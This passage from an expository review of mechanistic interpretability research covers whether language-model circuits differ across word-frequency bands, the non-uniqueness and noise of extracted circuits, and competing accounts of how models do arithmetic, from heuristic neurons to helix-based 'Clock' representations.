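The word-frequency band has a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges a circuit contains. Most of the variation also appears between circuits extracted from two datasets in the same band. In the largest model, two such circuits share only a little over half their edges. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words would see a similar difference, and might conclude that rare words have their own mechanism.

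### Edges that help on every band

To test that conclusion, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition. In the 1.4B model, the universal edges alone reached an accuracy of about 0.12. Adding one condition's specific edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, so the edges helped 97 percent as much on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. The lowest percentage for any model was 81, in the 70M model, which is poor at the task.

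The band-specific edges can also be left out. In the models above 70M, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the universal edges and the full circuit. Two different sets of edges can therefore fill most of the same gap, which we would expect if the model has several routes for the same information. If two routes are interchangeable, ACDC can delete the first with little effect, but the second then becomes necessary. Small differences between datasets can determine which route is kept. Consistent with this, about nine in ten band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three datasets for their band.

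Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits keep more edges. That is plausible, but it means a circuit can be part of the right mechanism and still lose a fifth of its accuracy on less common words.

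The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. In models above 70M parameters it did so at least 94 percent of the time, with almost no difference whether or not the prompts came from the same band. These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last of 24 layers in the 410M model and close to the end in most of the others. The model has probably computed its answer by then, so the swap is good evidence that it stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

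The transfer of edges and the heads themselves provide better evidence on that point. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that showed the standard induction pattern on this task belonged to the universal core. But predictions settled later for rare words, about 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72 percent for common ones.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on testing exactly the edges that ACDC selected. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to the output. In edge-level evaluation, only B receives A's original signal, and every other component receives A's signal from the corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, A counts as part of the circuit, so all its outgoing edges carry the original signal, including those that ACDC deleted.

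For the universal core of the 1.4B model, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model the difference was 22 points. The core lacks many of the full circuit's edges but contains 48 to 91 percent of its components, so source-level evaluation, which restores everything those components send out, brings back many of the missing edges. It also can't distinguish circuits with the same sending components but different edges.

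The coarser test does not always give the higher score. Miller and colleagues found that it gave the lower score for the indirect-object circuit, but they measured logit difference. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, while accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

### Whether the tests could have found a real difference

A failure to find specialization means little if the tests could not have detected it, so the researchers checked them on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it answers from a memorized table without using the earlier tokens. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table.

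In all six, the same procedure distinguished the rules. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits of different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect a difference as large as that between attention and MLPs. Two methods that share most of their heads would be harder to distinguish, and GPT-2 small may have two such methods for the two name orders.

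The tests could also miss a small same-band advantage. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models showed an advantage of about that size, 1.6 to 2.9 points. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation, because it nearly disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the three largest models showed an advantage of 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization is therefore still possible.

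The researchers could also have missed differences between token positions, because ACDC kept or deleted each edge at all positions together. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the circuits would still transfer. S2 hacking shows how much position can matter. The researchers also didn't look for different signals within a component, where Franco and colleagues found their clearest groups of prompts. So the word frequency result doesn't show that the differences between templates are phantom too.

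A smaller replication tested subject-verb agreement with nouns of varying frequency. The models had to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Across three noun-frequency bands matched for word length, edges specific to one band helped other bands 94 to 99 percent as much as they helped their own. Only the 410M model showed a significant same-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the explanation that the earlier asymmetry came from circuit size. The replication did not include the activation swaps.

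### Noise and non-uniqueness

Some of the variation between circuits is sampling noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact causal effect across prompts is often about half the mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching, a faster method, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean.

This noise also affects the circuits. Paraphrasing the prompts gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.561 for resampling the original prompts, so resampling changed the edges more than rewording did. A study that compares templates therefore needs to measure the overlap under resampling before it can attribute a difference to the wording. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

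Changing the settings of the search can have an even larger effect, although some of the lowest overlaps come from circuits that match the model poorly. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.071, but all the circuits in that comparison had 12 edges or fewer and disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. The greater-than task gives better evidence. Five settings produced circuits that each disagreed with the model on about 20 percent of prompts, yet their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices, traces how they affect a statement to a regulator, and concludes that circuit evidence does not hold up under defensible changes in the analysis.

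More data can reduce noise, but it can't help choose between explanations that are equally correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many such explanations in a network small enough to check completely. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each had on average about 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

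They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed interchange interventions perfectly, under a total of 159 different mappings onto the neurons. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

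This is a more serious problem than phantom specialization, because the XOR explanations can describe different computations, not just different routes for one computation, as the Pythia circuits apparently contain. So passing an interchange test doesn't establish a unique algorithm. It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, and language models learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

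Finding a complete circuit would partly solve the problem of redundant routes. It would include all the routes the model uses, so two pruned circuits that kept different routes could both be parts of it. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. A complete circuit would also be larger and harder to interpret.

### Shared components without a shared mechanism

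Conversely, a large overlap between two circuits doesn't show that they work the same way. Hanna and colleagues warned against this inference in 2024, when researchers often judged a search method by how many components of a known circuit it recovered. Across their tasks, overlap in components correlated strongly with transfer, at 0.86, but most of that correlation came from pairs of circuits that shared almost everything or almost nothing. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a moderate overlap of 0.64 and transferred well in both directions. The circuits for capitals and categories overlapped almost as much but did not transfer well in both directions.

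Overlap between two circuits fails as a guide to whether they compute the same thing, partly because it counts all edges equally. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input to the first MLP is essential for subject-verb agreement. Edge attribution patching scored this edge too low, and the circuits it found were completely unfaithful until they had about a thousand edges.

Interpreting overlap between circuits also requires a baseline from unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) provide one in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top-scoring 10 percent of heads and MLPs. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half the prompts.

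They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is. If ablating the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 50 on average, the specificity gap would be 10 points.

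| Circuit made of | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

At the level of attention heads and MLPs, prompts from the same task appear to share a mechanism, but so do prompts from different tasks. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, higher than the 0.23 overlap between circuits that two search methods found for the same task. At the level of neurons, each task depends on its own set, but few of those neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

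The overlap is large partly because the units are large. The smaller Gemma models have 26 MLPs each, and their circuits consist almost entirely of MLPs, so circuits for any two tasks will contain mostly the same ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, and one of the other three was a head that attends mainly to the start of the text. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95 percent, compared with 25 percent on other tasks. The specificity gap for heads and MLPs was also somewhat larger with the second search method, at 5.4 points.

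Li and Subramani conclude that shared components need not reflect a shared algorithm. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the circuits for the indirect-object and colored-objects tasks share 78 percent of their heads. We can't tell how much of this overlap reflects a shared algorithm without knowing how many heads the circuits for two unrelated tasks would share in that model.

### Running every circuit on every condition

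*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) advises against assuming that a circuit will either work or fail in a new setting. A researcher can test this by extracting several circuits for each condition and running each one, with only its selected edges kept, on new prompts from every condition. If a circuit from another condition does as well as those extracted for the condition being tested, the structural difference has no visible effect on the task. If it does worse, it may lack one connection or use a different method, and the score alone doesn't show which.

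Swapping activations can help separate the two if the swap comes early enough to move an intermediate result and not just the final answer. Franco and colleagues' groups for the two name orders would be a good place to try both tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the earlier study compared circuits across prompts without testing whether they transfer. If circuits for one name order worked equally well on the other, there would be less reason to think that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms.

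## Arithmetic on numerals: an algorithm or many heuristics

A model only has to find the right name in the prompt to finish a sentence about Mary and John, but to complete "226 − 68 =" it has to produce 158, which the prompt doesn't contain. Column subtraction would work for numbers of any size, while a table of memorized answers would cover only the problems in it. Circuit studies have found mechanisms between these two, but their conclusions differ on how close the mechanisms come to an algorithm. This matters for untested inputs, because an algorithm should work on them and a collection of narrow rules may not.

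### Where the answer first appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, located the parts of the model involved, mainly in GPT-J. Their prompts asked questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" in six templates, with numbers from 1 to 300. They copied the activation of one attention module or MLP from one question into another and measured

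effect = ½ × [ (P\*(new) − P(new)) / P(new) + (P(old) − P\*(old)) / P\*(old) ]

"Old" is the answer to the question the model is working on, and "new" is the answer to the question the activation came from. P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. If the probability of the new answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and that of the old one falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5.

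At the last token, the effect was large for the attention modules in layers 11 to 18 and for the MLPs around layer 20. To separate their roles, the researchers swapped activations between questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention modules mattered about as much as before, but the effect of those MLPs fell sharply. Attention therefore seems to bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs add information about the result. The experiment didn't show how the MLPs compute 32 from 25 and 7.

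### From whole layers to single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside those MLPs, mostly in Meta's Llama3-8B. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and the result also had to fit in one token, which in this model means at most 1,000. To find the circuit, they used 400 prompts that the model answered correctly, 100 for each of the four operators.

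Three attention heads matter for every operator. One copies the first number to the final position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. The circuits for addition, subtraction and division have six heads each, and the one for multiplication has 20. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. The probes predicted the answer reliably only at the final position and from layer 16 on.

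Faithfulness averaged 0.96 with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated. The researchers used the normalized formula, and their metric was the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. This metric is lenient, because a circuit that gave the right answer a logit of 19 and some wrong answer a logit of 20 on every prompt would score 0.95 before normalization despite answering every problem incorrectly.

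Each of the later MLPs has about 14,000 neurons, and few of them have a large effect when patched. The researchers kept only the top 200 per layer, about 1.5 percent, and still got high faithfulness. They ranked the neurons separately for each operator. The top sets for two operators had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.54, so they shared about 70 percent of their neurons.

### How narrow rules single out 158

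Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each top neuron for every pair of numbers and often found a recognizable pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens for numbers in that range. They call such a rule a heuristic and define five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
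|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | Results ending in 64 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtraction problems whose answer is 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of a few unrelated values (division only) | Results of 4, 5 or 7 |

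No rule of this kind can pick out 158 alone, since the range neuron favors 31 tokens. But the rules overlap in few places. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three neurons each add 1 to the logits of the results they favor:

| Rule for the result | 157 | 158 | 159 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
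| Total | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The right answer's score is 1 higher than the next-highest scores, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as each of those answers. With many more neurons, the gap can be much larger. The paper's title calls the whole collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" because, on this account, the rules need no particular order.

To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers listed the prompts that fit a heuristic and compared them with the same number of prompts that most activated the neuron. If the two lists shared at least 60 percent of their prompts, they counted the neuron as an example of that heuristic. By this test, 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic.

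That figure is less impressive for the broadest rules. About half of all addition prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that ignored parity would still score about 50 percent on the rule "the first number is even." The search also tests each neuron against many rules, including more than 200 modulo rules. The researchers chose the threshold after estimating the rate of false matches by hand. The 91 percent is good evidence that most of these neurons follow some numerical pattern, but weaker evidence that each neuron's assigned rule is the best description of it.

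A harder problem is that a neuron active for results between 150 and 180 already depends on both numbers in roughly the way subtraction does. The rule describes when the neuron is active, but not how earlier layers prepare an input that makes this possible. Part of the preparation happens in the first MLP, where some neurons respond to numbers above 100, numbers ending in 8, or numbers near 17 or 170. Some heuristic neurons in the later layers also respond to only one of the two numbers, and they often seem to provide information to the layers after them rather than promote an answer directly.

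### Removing the rules

If the heuristics produce the answers, removing one should lower accuracy on the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues zero-ablated all the neurons that matched a given heuristic and tested the model on 100 problems the heuristic covers and 100 it does not. Accuracy averaged 95 percent before the ablation. It fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the covered problems and by less on the others.

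Most answers survived because some neurons are inactive on part of the problems that their rule covers, and because other heuristics also support each answer. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore started from a single problem, identified the heuristics that fit its numbers and result, and ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. For "226 − 68 =", these could include neurons for an even first number and neurons for results between 150 and 180. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't fit the problem. The result was similar in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

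The second experiment is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers could tell which neurons a problem would depend on just from the numbers in it. But it doesn't rule out an algorithm. If a model did column subtraction, some of its neurons would presumably also matter only when the last digit was 8, and removing them would reduce accuracy most on those problems.

### Wrong answers and training history

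Llama3-8B gets 97 percent of these addition problems right, but only 84 percent of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the problems with wrong answers had more associated heuristic neurons on average. This is evidence against the idea that the model fails when a problem fits too few heuristics.

They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, given how active each one was. This total was slightly higher for the problems the model solved. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the right token too weakly. Both the difference and the sample are small. The conclusion also comes close to restating the failure, since a model gives a wrong answer whenever the right token's logit is too low relative to another's. A fuller test would also measure the support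 for the wrong answer.

The researchers used checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B's 143,000 training steps to test whether the model first learned a different mechanism and later replaced it with heuristics. They began at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At intermediate checkpoints, neurons that kept their role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. At every checkpoint, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers therefore found no sign of a different earlier mechanism. But even after training, Pythia solves only 30 percent of addition problems and 4 percent of subtraction problems, and the researchers tested only problems that it solved.

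### Numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied much the same models and concluded that they do use an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' internal vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

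Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a dial with T marks. On the dial with 10 marks, 26 and 86 share a position because they end in the same digit. The dial with 2 marks separates even from odd numbers, and the one with 100 marks gives every number below 100 its own position. The dials and the straight-line term a together trace out a helix.

On a dial, adding means turning. For 26 + 68, the hand on the 10-mark dial starts at 6 and moves 8 marks to 4, while on the 100-mark dial it goes from 26 to 94. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four steps:

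1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

To test the first step, they approximated the vector for a number with the closest helix and inserted the result into a prompt that originally contained another number. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. They also modeled the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons as combinations of the same waves. With all other neurons mean-ablated, the modeled inputs gave about 75 percent of the performance of the real ones.

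The third step is the weakest part of the account. The helix for the sum could come from the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but the two researchers could not find this multiplication in the model. The helix also did worse than a generic compression of the same size on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explained less than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms, partly because the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had found in Llama3-8B looked different from those in GPT-J.

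Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, reached a similar conclusion about LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by training linear probes at every layer. The probes could read the form of the problem first, then the carries and the sum by about layer 19, then the separate digits of the result. The right token usually became the model's top prediction only in the last few layers. Yan takes this order as a sign that the model computes the answer instead of recalling it, but doesn't claim that it follows the human procedure. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and heuristic neurons for result ranges and last digits would also make the sum readable. The order of the stages therefore doesn't show whether the model uses one algorithm or many heuristics.

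### One mechanism at two levels

The heuristics and Clock accounts overlap. A neuron that is active for even results follows a modulo heuristic and also responds to one position on the 2-mark dial. A neuron that is active for results ending in 8 matches both a digit pattern and a position on the 10-mark dial. The heuristics may therefore describe what single neurons do, while the Clock describes what groups of them do together.

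In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reading, using Llama-3.1-8B. They first identified the part of the residual stream that carries the sum, then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to it, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Zero-ablating these neurons cut accuracy at adding numbers between 1 and 100 from 95 to 24 percent. Ablating all the remaining neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86 percent. Both ablations left the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition, but not for the whole task.

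The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron is active at regular intervals of the sum and pushes the residual stream in its own direction on that group's dial. These pushes add up to a direction that points to the right mark, so no single neuron has to encode the sum. The group for period 2 consists of one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Ablating only these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbors, which have the wrong parity. Both accounts predict this shift, whether the model has lost one of many rules or one of six dials.

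The researchers also changed the positions on the dials directly, and the model's answer moved toward the number they chose. But they had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests the dials may not fully determine the answer.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) points to the same kind of compromise. It looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, it ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units neurons' activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended mixed answer 51 percent of the time for units, 33 percent for tens and 69 percent for hundreds. The problems involved no carries. About 60 percent of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of the digit circuits,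 so the result is better evidence of how the work is divided than of which neurons are essential.

For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, "heuristics" and "algorithm" may be two descriptions of one mechanism. The evidence for this is weaker elsewhere. Periods that divide 100 can't produce the heuristics for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 11. A neuron with a period of 100 that responded to results from 150 to 180 would also respond to those from 250 to 280, so a neuron that is active in only one range must depend on other information. Feucht and colleagues did not test multiplication or division, and warn against assuming that other models work the same way.

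The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the steps have an order. In GPT-J, some layers appear to build the sum and later ones to read it out, which is hard to reconcile with an unordered bag of heuristics. But the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to a single number also seem to prepare information for later layers, so even the heuristic account implies some order. A researcher could test this by ablating the neurons for one number's features and checking whether the later neurons for result ranges lose their pattern. If they do, the rules depend on each other like steps in a procedure.

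### Numbers outside the tested range

The addition problems with both numbers between 0 and 300 make up about 9 percent of all pairs below 1,000. An accuracy of 97 percent on them is good evidence about that region, and the faithfulness score of 0.96 covers only the part of it where the model was right. Neither figure shows that the model has a procedure for all numbers. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is of no use for a result of 5,158, although one for results ending in 8 might be. (These studies used numerals, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines whether the same neurons serve text and code.)

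The Clock doesn't guarantee extrapolation either. All its periods divide 100, so 58 and 158 occupy the same position on every dial, and the model needs the straight-line term or something else to distinguish them. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark saw an abrupt change in the vectors at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum of 14 from a question about months into an addition prompt, their model sometimes made a related error and answered 114.

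Even inside the tested region, a model can make errors that are consistent with a working algorithm. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by 10 in more than 70 percent of cases. Forgotten carries don't seem to be the cause, because problems that required a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low. Answers that are off by 10 have the same position as the right answer on the dials with 2, 5 and 10 marks, so the researchers suspect a fault in the step that turns the helix into a token. Imperfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence for heuristics, because an algorithm that runs on noisy signals also makes mistakes.

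The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-J solved 80.5 percent of additions below 100 when the prompt told it to output only a number. It solved 23 percent in the heuristics study, where the prompts lacked that instruction and used numbers up to 300. The two tests differ in both range and wording, but Kantamneni and Tegmark report that adding the instruction improved accuracy considerably.

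The computation often fails when a problem includes a third number. GPT-J solved fewer than 10 percent of the three-number problems that Stolfo and colleagues gave it. In Pythia 2.8B, the strong effect of the late MLPs appeared on such problems only after fine-tuning, which raised accuracy to about 40 percent. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) found that GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12 percent of additions and subtractions with three numbers. In 62 percent of cases, they could detect at most one of the three numbers in the information that the attention modules brought to the last token. The model may therefore fail because too few of the numbers reach the MLPs that would have to combine them.

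Longer numbers change the task because they no longer fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that human procedures depend on splitting numbers into digits, so studying a model that reads one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this caution with models trained on addition from scratch. When the answer spanned several tokens, each holding up to three digits, training forced the models to develop circular representations. When the answer was a single token, the models could learn several strategies, and which representation they developed depended on the optimizer.

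Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied long numbers directly, by having Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum from left to right, so it has to anticipate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount flowing into the hundreds is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

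Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of the unrounded amount instead of an exact carry. A small error is harmless when the amount is 1.51, but at 1.98 it could push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. As this predicts, the model's mistakes were mostly off by one and clustered where the amount was close to a whole number. The account assumes that the model adds up each column correctly, but unlike an average score, it indicates which untested problems the model is more likely to get wrong.

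The noisy-carry model works less well for multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small language models 16,991 multiplications and looked only at the answers. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry model predicted error rates on products of two-digit numbers less accurately than a constant rate would. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. This would make sense if a period of 2 survives noise better than a period of 10, although the researchers did not look inside the model to check. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B, though the last two were much less accurate.

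Accuracy also fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Qwen3.5-2B solved about 67 percent of multiplications with numbers of one or two digits, but 26.5 percent of those with two three-digit numbers. The models in these tests had to answer immediately. A deployed model can often use a calculator for larger problems. Its reliability then depends on whether it calls the tool correctly, which none of these circuits explain.

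## Arithmetic in word problems, code and other languages

Researchers identified heuristic neurons, each of which follows a narrow numerical rule, using prompts that contained only two numbers, an operator and an equals sign. Users are more likely to ask a model for arithmetic in a word problem, a line of code or a question about dates. Changing the format changes how the model must find the numbers and the operation, but once it has them, it could still add them with the same neurons. Researchers have tested whether it does so in stories, code, calendar questions and number words in three languages, and their results seem to conflict.

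### Neurons shared by sums, stories and code

The form-invariance study from the previous section compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each format, the researchers used a fast estimate of patching effects to shortlist MLP neurons at the last token, then patched those neurons to measure their effects directly. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats.

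They tested these shared neurons in two ways, both limited to the MLPs of the later layers. First, they kept only the shared neurons and mean-ablated the others. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's, while multiplication and division needed more. Second, they ablated only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, but ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

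Faithfulness here is the lenient score that Nikankin and colleagues used, so a high value doesn't guarantee correct answers. The first test also leaves attention and the earlier layers intact, so it shows that the shared neurons are enough once the rest of the model has processed the problem. That processing may differ between formats.

The researchers also labeled the shared neurons by type of rule, such as a range of results or a remainder of one of the numbers. In the largest model, only 30.6 percent of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, averaged over the four operators. The figure was 53.9 percent for addition and 20.1 percent for multiplication. Partial agreement was more common, because a neuron can have several labels. The average Jaccard similarity between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.75.

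Some of that agreement would occur by chance. For multiplication, the real labels had a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.57 when the labels were randomly reassigned. Exact matches exceeded chance more clearly, at 20.1 percent compared with 2.4 percent. But an exact match only means that the type of rule is the same, so a neuron for results from 150 to 180 in sums and from 400 to 430 in code would count as a match. The labels show that most shared neurons keep broadly similar roles, but not that each follows the same rule.

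### Repairing wrong answers

A model may solve a problem in one format and fail on it in another, and bare problems aren't always the easiest. Researchers gave Llama-3-8B 2,520 multiplications in three formats, and it solved 96.9 percent as code, 75.4 percent as bare problems and 65.3 percent as stories. When the model had solved a problem as code or as a story but failed on the bare version, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one.

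Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. For division, activations from stories corrected about 90 percent of failures. Activations from code were less reliable, and copying more of them made the results worse. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing. The researchers conclude that most failures across formats come from different activation states of one shared circuit.

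The repair could also work by copying a finished answer from the successful run into the failed one. Suppose a model computes 36 + 47 correctly in code but fails on the bare sum. In the successful run, neurons for results ending in 3 and for results near 80 are active. Copying their activations into the failed run raises the logit of 83, even if that run did no useful addition.

Two other findings from the study make this plausible. In all three formats, linear probes could read the answer from Llama-3-8B more than half the time by layer 19, and the interventions were in the later layers. For addition, at least three quarters of the shared neurons' labels described the result rather than the numbers being added. The random-neuron control can't separate the two explanations, because random neurons are unlikely to either carry the answer or help compute it.

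The test is more informative when the two problems use different numbers. If a researcher copies activations from 25 + 31 in code into the prompt "36 + 47 =" and the model answers 56, those activations carry the result of the first problem. If the researcher copies only the activations for 31 and the model answers 67, the model must have added 36 and 31, because neither original problem has that answer.

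### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues made swaps of both kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as what month comes six months after August. For each task, they trained a method to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that held one variable, such as the starting month, so that they could replace that variable without changing the rest.

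One swap took the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". The original answers are April and June, but a model that combined October with two months should answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, so the model had apparently begun to combine the starting month with the number of months.

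Feucht and colleagues also moved results between tasks. When they transferred the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month corresponding to 14. This worked about as often as the model answers such month questions correctly on its own. Moving results from month questions into addition prompts produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time.

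The swaps between tasks transfer a result, so they show only that the model represents results in the same format for sums and months. The evidence for a shared computation comes from the 28 neurons in layer 18 described in the previous section, which have similar activation patterns in all four tasks and write to the same dials. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of this work, suggests that having a limited number of parameters makes a model more likely to reuse them across related tasks during training.

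This shared computation can succeed even when the final answer is wrong. The model often failed on questions like "twenty months after October", but swaps from failed questions into addition prompts revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

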